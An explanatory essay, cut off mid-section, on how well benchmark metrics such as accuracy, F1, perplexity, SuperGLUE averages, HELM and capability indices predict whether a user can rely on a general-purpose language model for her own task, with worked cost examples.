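# How well benchmark scores can guide reliance on general-purpose language models

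## What is calibrated reliance, and what is a benchmark score?

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, and then adjust it to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a contract, translate a letter, answer a medical question or write software, and its developers usually do not know which of these a given customer will want.

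Researchers and developers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. This kind of scoring needs a ground truth, which is the answer or outcome that the scorer treats as correct. For MMLU, the ground truth is an answer key. A suite is a group of benchmarks reported together, often as one average. SuperGLUE, for example, is a suite of language-understanding tests. A general score is a result on a benchmark or suite that was not built for the user's own task.

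People use general scores to decide how far to rely on a model for some other task. A lawyer may learn that a model answers 85% of MMLU questions correctly, but she wants to know whether it will give the right filing deadline in her case. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use this same figure as an example of a result that the general public may be unable to interpret. The model's accuracy on deadlines, the lawyer's judgment of that accuracy, and what she does with the model's answer are three separate things. She may correctly judge that the model is unreliable on deadlines and still copy its answer because she is short of time.

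### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on a model's output, which is different from saying that one trusts it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automated machinery, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that also depends on other factors. For example, an operator may trust a system but leave it off because engaging it takes too much effort. Overreliance is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and underreliance is relying on it less than its performance warrants. The review includes examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

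A person's trust can fail to match a system's capability in more than one way. Lee and See define calibration as the overall match between the two. Resolution is how finely trust varies as capability varies, and functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function instead of the whole system. Someone who knows only a model's average score may trust it about the right amount overall, but trust it equally for summarising contracts, which it may do well, and for counting days to a deadline, which it may not do well.

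### When to accept an answer unchecked

Calibrated reliance means relying on a model as much as is justified by its actual chance of being right and by how serious an error would be. It involves two decisions that are easy to confuse. A person or firm first decides whether to use a model for a kind of task, and reviews that decision occasionally. They then decide, for each output, whether to accept it as it stands or check it first.

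The simplest rule for the single output comes from comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *c* the cost of checking it, and *L* the loss if an error goes unnoticed. Suppose that a check always finds an error and repairs it. Someone who checks then pays *c* whatever the answer turns out to be. Someone who accepts the answer unchecked pays nothing if it is right and *L* if it is wrong, which comes to (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, that is, when

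*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

If a check costs $5 and an unnoticed error costs $100, the threshold is 95%. At *p* = 90%, an unchecked answer costs $10 on average, twice the price of a check. At 98%, it costs only $2 on average, so checking costs more than it saves. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) applies the same principle to a language model that relies on an imperfect partner. It counts the model's reliance as calibrated when the model picks the action, such as delegating or verifying, with the lowest expected cost.

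The rule assumes that losses can be added up and averaged over many cases, which is more reasonable for invoices than for drug doses. It also assumes that every error costs the same, that the check is perfect, and that repairs are free. If a check finds only half of the errors, it is worth less, and the threshold falls to 90%. If repairing a detected error costs a further $20, each detection saves $80 instead of $100, and the threshold is 93.75%.

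The effort needed to check an answer also depends on what the program provides with it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a program that judges whether a maze has a way through. If it answers "yes" and draws the path, anyone can check the answer quickly, but a bare "yes" leaves the user to solve the maze. A drawn path can confirm that there is a way through, but a path that runs into a wall does not prove that there is none. Fok and Weld found that the program's explanations allowed no such check in most of the tasks that researchers had studied, such as predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again.

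Whether to use the model at all also depends on the cost of doing the task without it. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a task that costs $20 by hand. Accepting its answers unchecked would cost $30 a case on average. Checking each answer for $5 and redoing the wrong ones by hand would cost $5 + 0.3 × $20 = $11. This is less than either accepting the answers unchecked or doing every case by hand, so the model is well worth using here, provided every answer is checked.

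The largest assumption is that the user knows *p*, the chance that this particular answer is right, which can differ greatly from the model's average accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 95% of a firm's questions, with 99% accuracy on the easier five-sixths and 75% on the rest. With the costs above, accepting every answer costs an average of $5 a question, the same as checking every answer. A user who can recognise the hard questions and checks only those pays an average of about $1.67 a question.

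### Calibrated reliance and calibrated confidence

The model's own stated confidence is one possible source for *p*. Model confidence calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023) warn against substituting the probability that a language model assigns to a string of words. This is the probability of the wording, so a correct answer can get a low figure simply because there are many ways to phrase it.

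Confidence calibration is a property of a model, while calibrated reliance is a property of a person using it, and either can exist without the other. A user may ignore well-calibrated confidence, or may rely sensibly on an overconfident model if she has learned that it is right on 80% of her cases when its stated confidence is 99%. A model that is right nine times in ten and gives 90% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong answers.

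### Two standards for appropriate reliance

Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. *Appropriate Reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, starts from this definition. Accepting an incorrect output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. Researchers can measure reliance by the percentage of correct outputs that users agree with and the percentage of incorrect outputs that they disagree with. Reliance is best when both are 100%.

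Passi and colleagues acknowledge that this presupposes a known ground truth and outputs that are wholly right or wholly wrong, and they suggest that expected correctness suits generative models better. The suggestion goes back to Fok and Weld, who distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Under the strategy-graded view, a person should follow the model when it can be expected to do better than she would. Their objection to grading by outcome is hard to answer. If a model recommends two loan applications that are identical on paper, and one borrower later repays while the other defaults, grading by outcome counts following the model as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

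Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the strategy-graded idea into something that one can calculate. In their set-up a person first answers alone, then sees the model's answer, and then chooses between the two. Her reliance level is

γ = Pr[she chooses the model's answer | the two answers differ].

(When the two answers agree, we can't tell which one she followed.) Her reliance is compared with that of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, knows the statistical relation between all of these and the truth, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. This ideal user's level of reliance is the appropriate one. Guo and colleagues call the ideal user's expected payoff the rational benchmark, *R*, which is unrelated to benchmarks in the sense of test sets. Their rational baseline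 is the expected payoff from always following whichever source is better on average.

The same person can do badly by one of these standards and perfectly by the other. Suppose a user alone answers 60 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and a model answers 90 correctly, with independent errors. The user cannot tell from the questions which of the model's answers are wrong, so she follows it every time and scores 90. By the accept-right, reject-wrong definition, she has overrelied ten times and rejected none of the model's wrong answers. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, her reliance is faultless. She and the model can be expected to differ on 42 questions, with the model right on 36 and the user right on 6, and a rational user who could not tell which were which would also side with the model every time.

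Change one thing: the six questions now carry a visible mark, say because they all concern events later than the model's training data. The ideal user rejects the model's answer on those six and scores 96. Anyone who scores less has lost points in one or both of two ways, which Guo and colleagues separate by asking what the best possible score would be for someone with her reliance level. The distance from *R* down to that score is reliance loss, from following the model too often or too seldom. The distance from there to her actual score is discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases. (They then divide both by the gap between *R* and the baseline, so that experiments can be compared; the table gives plain points.)

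| What the user does in the 42 disagreements | Reliance level | Expected score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the model | 100% | 90 | 6 | 0 |
| Rejects six answers at random | 86% | 85.7 | 0 | 10.3 |
| Rejects the six marked answers | 86% | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The user in the middle row relies on the model exactly as often as she should, yet does worse than the user who follows it blindly, because the model's overall accuracy doesn't show which six answers to reject. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. Participants followed the model somewhat too often, but most of the lost payoff came from following it on the wrong questions.

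The framework covers only a choice between two given answers. Guo and colleagues say that it may not suit numerical estimates, where people often settle on a figure of their own. It suits a long memo even less, since users may rely on some parts of an output and reject others, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe. The framework's ideal user also knows how often each source is right in each kind of case. Fok and Weld list some ways an actual user might learn this. One is from the features of the case at hand, as when experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Another is from past performance. A benchmark score is evidence of this second kind, but it records performance on somebody else's cases.

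### Why general-purpose models make the problem harder

A specialised classifier's track record usually comes from cases much like the user's own. To build a program that classifies loan applicants as likely or unlikely to repay, a developer collects old applications with known outcomes, trains the program on most of them and holds out the rest as a test set. If new applicants resemble the old ones, the program's accuracy on the test set estimates its accuracy in use. The estimate fails when applicants change, but there is only one task and one test set, so it is clear what the score is meant to predict.

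A general-purpose model has neither a fixed task nor fixed behaviour. Liao and Wortman Vaughan contrast classical models, whose inputs and outputs have a well-defined structure, with language models, whose capabilities even their creators cannot fully anticipate. Without a fixed task, there is no single collection of cases from which to hold out a test set. The model's behaviour can also vary, because the same prompt can produce different replies, a different prompt can steer the model differently, and providers update models without publishing the details. Models have become far more capable since Liao and Wortman Vaughan wrote in 2023, but none of these difficulties depends on a model being weak.

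One response has been to test models on a wide range of tasks. BIG-bench, built by more than 400 researchers, has over 200 language tasks, and Liao and Wortman Vaughan doubt that the people who need the results can make sense of so many. They find more structure in HELM, another large collection, which reports results by scenario, such as answering questions about English-language news. They also ask what a model's result on a human exam, such as the bar exam, is a valid proxy for.

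Their central complaint is that evaluators seldom ask whom an evaluation is for. Their example is a search engine built on a language model. Its developers, who will adapt the underlying model further, want to know what that model might be able to do. An auditor wants to know whether the finished search engine meets a standard, and a test of the underlying model may be irrelevant to that. Finding out whether the search engine is valuable to its users requires studying them as they use it. Researchers who track progress in the field need a figure they can compare across models, so a general score suits them best. The lawyer with the filing deadline needs to know how often the product on her screen gets that kind of question right when she asks it in her own way.

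## What do accuracy, F1 and perplexity measure?

Every benchmark has a rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Accuracy, F1 and perplexity are among the most common, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another. None of the three measures how serious an error would be for the user.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right:

accuracy = correct answers / all answers.

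Accuracy counts every item equally, so it depends on the mix of items in the test. The model in the earlier example, with 99% on easy questions and 75% on hard ones, would drop from 95% to 87% overall if half of the questions were hard instead of a sixth. A firm that sends it only hard questions will get correct answers to about 75% of them, whichever overall figure the developer published.

Accuracy also means little without knowing what a trivial strategy would score. If 95% of a company's invoices are genuine, a program that passes every invoice is 95% accurate but catches no fraud.

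### F1

Researchers often use F1 when a program has to find something, such as the fraudulent invoices. The cases it should find are the positives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the program flags. Write TP for positives that it flags, FP for negatives that it flags by mistake, and FN for positives that it misses. Then

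precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN), and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. A program that passes every invoice has no true positives, so its F1 is 0.

F1 depends heavily on how common the positives are. Suppose a program is right on 90% of positives and 90% of negatives, and it handles 1,000 cases.

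| | Half the cases are positive | 5% of the cases are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged (TP) | 450 | 45 |
| Positives missed (FN) | 50 | 5 |
| Negatives flagged (FP) | 50 | 95 |
| Negatives passed | 450 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 32% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The program correctly identifies 90% of positives and 90% of negatives in both columns. In the second, however, there are 19 negatives for every positive, so a 10% error rate on negatives produces more false alarms than there are frauds. Accuracy stays at 90% despite this, while F1 falls to 0.47. The drop in F1 is a useful warning, but a user deciding what to rely on also needs to know how often each kind of answer is right. When positives are rare, as in the second column, a flag is right about one time in three, while a pass is right 99.4% of the time (855 of 860). It would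 be sensible to check every flag and accept most passes unchecked.

The formula for F1 leaves out the invoices that the program correctly passes, so swapping the labels changes the score. Counting genuine invoices as the positives raises the F1 for the same 1,000 decisions in the second column from 0.47 to 0.94.

F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which few users would do. Suppose 90 invoices in a batch are fraudulent. One program flags 60 invoices, 54 of them fraudulent, so its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.6. Another flags 135, 81 of them fraudulent, so its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.9. Both have an F1 of 0.72. If a missed fraud costs $100 and a false alarm costs $5, the first program's errors cost $3,630 and the second's cost $1,170.

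### SuperGLUE and the single average

SuperGLUE, for example, combines these metrics into one general score. Its predecessor, GLUE, a suite of nine English language-understanding tasks, became too easy in little more than a year. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, while people without expert training scored an estimated 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) therefore kept GLUE's two hardest tasks in *SuperGLUE* and added six harder ones. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but systems at the time could not.

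The table gives estimates of human performance and the scores of a baseline that always picks the most common answer or does something similar. Where a task has two metrics, the scores are in the same order.

| Task | What the system has to do | Metric | Commonest answer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | Accuracy | 62.3 | 89.0 |
| CB | Decide whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open | F1 / accuracy | 21.7 / 48.4 | 95.8 / 98.9 |
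| COPA | Pick the likelier of two causes or effects | Accuracy | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | Mark each candidate answer to a question as true or false | F1 / exact match | 61.1 / 0.3 | 81.8 / 51.9 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name after reading a news article | F1 / exact match | 33.4 / 32.5 | 91.7 / 91.3 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | Accuracy | 50.3 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | Accuracy | 50.0 | 80.0 |
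| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | Accuracy | 65.1 | 100.0 |
| Average | | | 47.1 | 89.8 |

"F1" refers to three different calculations here. For CB, it is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers. A system that always gives the most common answer is right 48.4% of the time. Its F1 is 0.65 for that answer and 0 for the other two, so its average is 0.217. For MultiRC, F1 is calculated over all the candidate answers pooled together. A system that marks every answer as true scores fairly well because it misses no true answer, but it almost always fails on exact match, which requires every answer to a question to be marked correctly. For ReCoRD, F1 measures how much the words in the system's answer overlap with those in the correct name.

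Where a task had two metrics, Wang and colleagues averaged them first. They then averaged the eight task scores with equal weight, because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. This gives individual test items very different weights. WSC has 146 items and ReCoRD has about 10,000, so one WSC question about a pronoun counts as much as about 68 ReCoRD questions about the news.

The average also doesn't show how the scores are spread. A system that scores 85 on all eight tasks averages 85, and so does one that scores 95 on seven tasks and 15 on the eighth. The two may be equally good to a researcher who wants to rank general methods. But a user should avoid the second system if their work resembles the eighth task, and prefer it if their work resembles any of the others. In a milder case from Wang and colleagues' own results, BERT, the leading kind of model at the time, averaged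 69.0 against the baseline's 47.1 but scored 64.3 on WSC, slightly worse than always giving the same answer.

The choice of tasks limits what the average can show, even when all eight scores are good. Wang and colleagues excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes, and some text-generation tasks because the automatic metrics for them were poor. A high SuperGLUE score was therefore never direct evidence of how well a model would handle the lawyer's deadlines or memos. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate copy of BERT for each task, so BERT's average was not the score of a single model like those customers now buy.

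### Passing the human baseline

Systems overtook the human average of 89.8 within four years. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that people ranked eighth on the leaderboard. The best systems beat them on five of the eight tasks, by as much as 7.8 F1 points on MultiRC, but people still led on COPA, WiC and WSC.

Declerck and colleagues argue that this did not justify calling the systems superhuman. The systems answered every test question, but for most tasks people answered only a sample of 100, which for BoolQ was 3% of the test set. People scored 89% on the BoolQ sample, with a margin of error of about six points either way, and the best system scored 92.4%, so chance alone could account for the difference. The human scores were also not comparable with one another. Most came from a majority vote among several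 people, which removes individual slips, but the WiC score was an average of individual scores. Pay differed too, averaging $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD and $23.75 for six of the other tests.

Some of the answer keys were also wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key has "yes" for whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader loses points on such items, but a system may gain them if its training examples came from the same source and contain the same quirks. Its score then partly measures how well it has learned those quirks.

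These objections weaken the claim that systems had surpassed people, but as Declerck and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that it is false. They also matter less for reliance than the word "superhuman" implies, because the systems at the top of the leaderboard were specialised for the tests. In results that Declerck and colleagues cite, ChatGPT, the general-purpose product the public was using in early 2023, scored 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gives 50. Models have improved greatly since then, and SuperGLUE is now mainly of historical interest, but a comparison with "human performance" still depends on which people took the test, how many items they saw and how much they were paid.

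### Perplexity

Accuracy and F1 require someone to decide which answers are right. Perplexity requires only a text and the probabilities that a model assigns to it. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came in position *i*, the perplexity over *N* tokens is

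perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ* ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token. This mean is the loss that developers try to reduce when they train a model, so ranking models by perplexity or by loss gives the same order. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that gives every actual token a probability of 1. A model that always splits its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the actual one, has a perplexity of 10.

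Suppose the correct answer to the lawyer's question is 100 tokens long, and a model gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The mean negative log-probability is 0.105 and the perplexity is 1.11. Now let the probability of the one decisive token, the day of the month, drop to 0.05. The mean becomes

(99 × 0.105 + 3.00) / 100 = 0.134,

and the perplexity is 1.14. The model would now almost never write the right date, but its perplexity has hardly moved. It would have moved just as far if the probability of every token had slipped from 0.9 to 0.874, which would make little difference to the deadline.

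One remedy is to look at the tokens separately. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of nearly identical prompts and checks whether the difference in perplexity comes from the few words that should matter. Someone has to specify those words in advance.

The dilution gets worse as texts get longer. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a broad class of language models that always choose the likeliest token. If such a model can copy some arbitrarily long string of zeros and ones with near certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its perplexity on them is almost perfect. Changing one digit in a very long input barely changes the model's output probabilities, so the model copies the string as if the digit had not changed. Perplexity averages over the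 whole string, which makes the penalty for one wrong digit negligible. The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, with a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final one correctly fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings drew closer together. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes stopped early.

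Averaging is not the only difficulty, because perplexity mixes correctness with confidence. For yes/no questions that a model always answers with the same confidence *q*, Veličković and colleagues write the logarithm of perplexity as

−*a* ln *q* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*),

where *a* is accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has a perplexity of 1.60. One that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident has a perplexity of 1.53, so perplexity favours the less accurate model. This isn't simply a defect. The second model has better confidence calibration, and a user who relies on stated confidence may be better off with it. But someone who sees only the perplexities cannot tell whether the better figure comes from more correct answers or from more honest doubt.

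Veličković and colleagues also tracked one small model as it was trained to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On strings of the lengths used in training, lower perplexity was strongly correlated with higher F1 (a correlation of −0.94). On much longer strings the correlation disappeared, and the version of the model with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. This is a toy task, but a user's documents may also differ from the text on which a developer measured perplexity.

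Researchers sometimes use perplexity to evaluate a text instead of a model, by measuring how predictable the text is to a model. But predictable text is not always good. In an example from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest.

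Perplexities of models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and the perplexity formula divides by the number of pieces. Suppose two models each assign a probability of one in ten billion to the same 50-character sentence, so that neither predicts it better. If one tokenizer cuts the sentence into 10 tokens, that model's perplexity is 10. If the other cuts it into 20, its model's perplexity is 3.2. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead:

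bits per character = −log₂ *p*(text) / number of characters.

Both models then get 0.66. This repairs the comparison between tokenizers, but one wrong date in a long answer still makes almost no difference.

### Does lower loss mean better performance on tasks?

These weaknesses would matter less if loss reliably predicted how well a model does on tasks, and Huang and colleagues found a strong relation between the two. They measured bits per character for 31 publicly available models on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with average scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation was about −0.95 in each of the three areas. They matched the text to the ability being tested, for instance by comparing results on code with scores on programming benchmarks. They also used base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. That training changes how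 a model predicts arbitrary text, so this evidence is less direct for the products that most people use.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used the relation to make forecasts. They trained 104 models of different sizes and fitted the equation

error = ε − *k* × perplexity^(−γ),

in which ε, *k* and γ are constants estimated from the data. From smaller models they then predicted the average error of a much larger one on 17 tasks. The prediction was within 0.05% to 2.94% of the true value, depending on the training text. Predictions for single tasks were far worse. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, they missed by between 26% and 82%. The errors on individual tasks presumably cancel out in the average, which helps a developer choosing between training methods but does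 nothing for someone who needs one of the tasks.

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a list of 46 because a small model already did clearly better than chance on them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse or showed no clear trend. The two results are compatible, and they differ partly because the groups counted different tasks. Users usually can't limit themselves to tasks that small models already do well, so the figure for all 46 is more relevant here, although it comes from models that are small by today's standards.

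Lourie and colleagues also found that which model looks better can depend on the text used to measure loss. They used CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, to compare models trained on C4, a large collection of text, with models trained on RedPajama, another such collection. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, but at the same loss on program code, the C4 models did better.

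Training text seems to explain much of the disagreement. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the relation between a model's loss on one text and its loss on another, or on a task, depends mainly on what the model was trained on, and little on its size, tokenizer or even basic design. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by assuming that models trained on the same text to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even where nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. This assumption is useful to a laboratory that holds its training text fixed, but not to a customer comparing products from several companies, whose models were trained on different and mostly undisclosed text. Some older evidence also contradicts the assumption. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that, in experiments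 with earlier models, larger models did better on tasks than smaller ones with the same loss.

A developer can also forecast accuracy without using loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from the amount of training computation. They argue that predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy adds the errors of two steps. On 12 benchmarks, their predictions for larger models missed by 4.7% on average, ranging from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a set of programming problems. This is good evidence that individual benchmark scores can be predictable. However, the method applies only within one training recipe, and each benchmark needs its own fitted curve, so it can't predict scores on a task unless smaller models have been tested on it.

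*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a buyer's position. It ranks 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Loss on ordinary web text predicted the rankings poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would be a perfect match). Patel and colleagues then ran each model over worked solutions to the benchmark problems and recorded, token by token, measurements such as how often the model's first choice matched the solution and how uncertain the model was. A combination of these measurements reached a correlation of 0.81, though they chose the combination using the models' known scores on four other benchmarks. An existing method that measures a weighted loss on such solutions reached only 0.33, so using good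 solutions as the text was not enough by itself.

The contrast with the −0.95 that Huang and colleagues found probably has several causes. They studied base models, used text matched to the ability in question and averaged over benchmarks, while Patel and colleagues tested generic text against single benchmarks on models with further training. The second situation is much more like that of the lawyer choosing a product. For her, a lower loss is weak evidence of better performance, and in any case it gives no estimate of *p*, the chance that an answer is right. (Whether one benchmark score forecasts another is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

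### HELM: several metrics for each scenario

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, addresses the narrowness of single metrics. It defines a scenario as a combination of a task, a subject area and a language, and pairs 16 core scenarios with seven categories of metric, including accuracy, confidence calibration, robustness and efficiency. The original evaluation measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations. HELM reports a grid of results instead of a single number like SuperGLUE's, so a model's failure on one scenario is not hidden in an average by good results on seven others.

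The grid still covers only the scenarios its designers chose. HELM-lite, a smaller version with ten test sets, includes one for law and one for medicine. The lawyer would learn more from the law column than from an overall average, but a score on general legal questions may not hold for filing deadlines. Extra metrics also don't make the test items more trustworthy. If a model has already seen the questions, every metric computed from its answers is suspect. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models on the test sets of all ten HELM-lite scenarios.

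Readers of HELM must also decide for themselves which metric matters. Suppose a firm has 100 questions and can choose between two models. The first is right on 90% of them and gives 90% confidence on every answer. The second is right on only 85%, but it gives 99% confidence on 80 answers and 29% on the other 20, and those percentages match how often it is right in each group. As before, a check costs $5 and an unnoticed error $100. With the first model, the firm does best to check everything, for $500. With the second, it can accept the 80 confident answers, at an expected cost of $80 in errors, and check the other 20 for $100. The less accurate model therefore reduces the expected cost from $500 to $180. If an unnoticed error cost $1,000, the firm would do best to check every answer from either model, and the second model's advantage would disappear.

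## Does a general score predict success on a new task?

General scores are fairly good evidence of which model is better, at least when the models are far apart, so they can help a lawyer choose between two products for answering deadline questions. They are much weaker evidence of how often a model will be right, which she needs to know to decide whether to accept its answers unchecked. An average score gives no indication of which answers will be wrong, which she needs to know if she wants to check only some of them.

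### Why scores rise and fall together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two sets of mathematics problems, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a reasonable guide to its rank in programming, and a somewhat better guide to its rank on another mathematics test.

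Researchers often condense such correlations with principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It then looks for another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If *n* benchmarks have equal spread and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component is simply their average, and its share of the variation is

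(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If 12 benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.79, the first principal component captures 81% of the variation in scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found almost exactly that on a public leaderboard, where 12 benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79 and the first component captured 79.4% of the variation. A large first component therefore follows from high correlations and isn't separate evidence that models have a general ability.

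Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used components to make predictions. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component, a weighted average of all eight, captured nearly 80% of the variation. The next two emphasised reasoning and programming, and the three together captured about 97%. To predict a model's accuracy *a* on some other task, they fitted the equation

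ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *α* + *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃,

where *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the model's values on the three components.

Ruan and colleagues estimated the constants from 47 weaker models and predicted the accuracy of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included some, such as unscrambling words, on which performance had seemed to jump unpredictably as models grew. The predictions were close, and much closer than predictions based on the amount of training computation. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that had not yet come out, and these held up on 20 models released by September. They also used the results of weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's score on two suites that test models as agents, which must complete tasks with many steps. This last test is weak evidence because it held out only the top tenth of the models.

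The constants in the equation come from the results of dozens of models on the same task, so the method predicts how a new model will do on a task that other models have already been tested on. The lawyer needs a different prediction, which is how a familiar model will do on a new task.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has the same limitation. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The method chooses these numbers so that the formula

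expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

fits the known results as closely as possible. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points higher should score 73%, and one twenty points higher should score 88%. Epoch AI publishes a curve of this kind for each benchmark, but nobody can draw one for the lawyer's deadlines until someone has tried several models on them. The index's units also need care. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ, so equal gaps on the index need not be equal gaps in ability.

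Researchers disagree about how many factors explain the scores. Zhu lists earlier studies that found one, three and eight factors, partly because they used different rules for when to stop counting. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the results also conflict because the collections of tests were not diverse enough.

For an unusual task, the cause of the correlations between benchmark scores matters more than the number of factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but they improve together because customers want them all and developers work on them all. Scores on popular benchmarks would look much the same in both worlds. Performance on a task that no developer had worked on, such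 as applying one local court's filing rules, would improve with general progress only in the deep world.

The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world in the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half of the variation. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming, which apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

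### Predicting the order and predicting the level

Suppose that models' scores on the lawyer's task have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.8 with a general score. Someone who predicts the task score from the general score will still make errors, with a standard deviation of

15 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 9 points.

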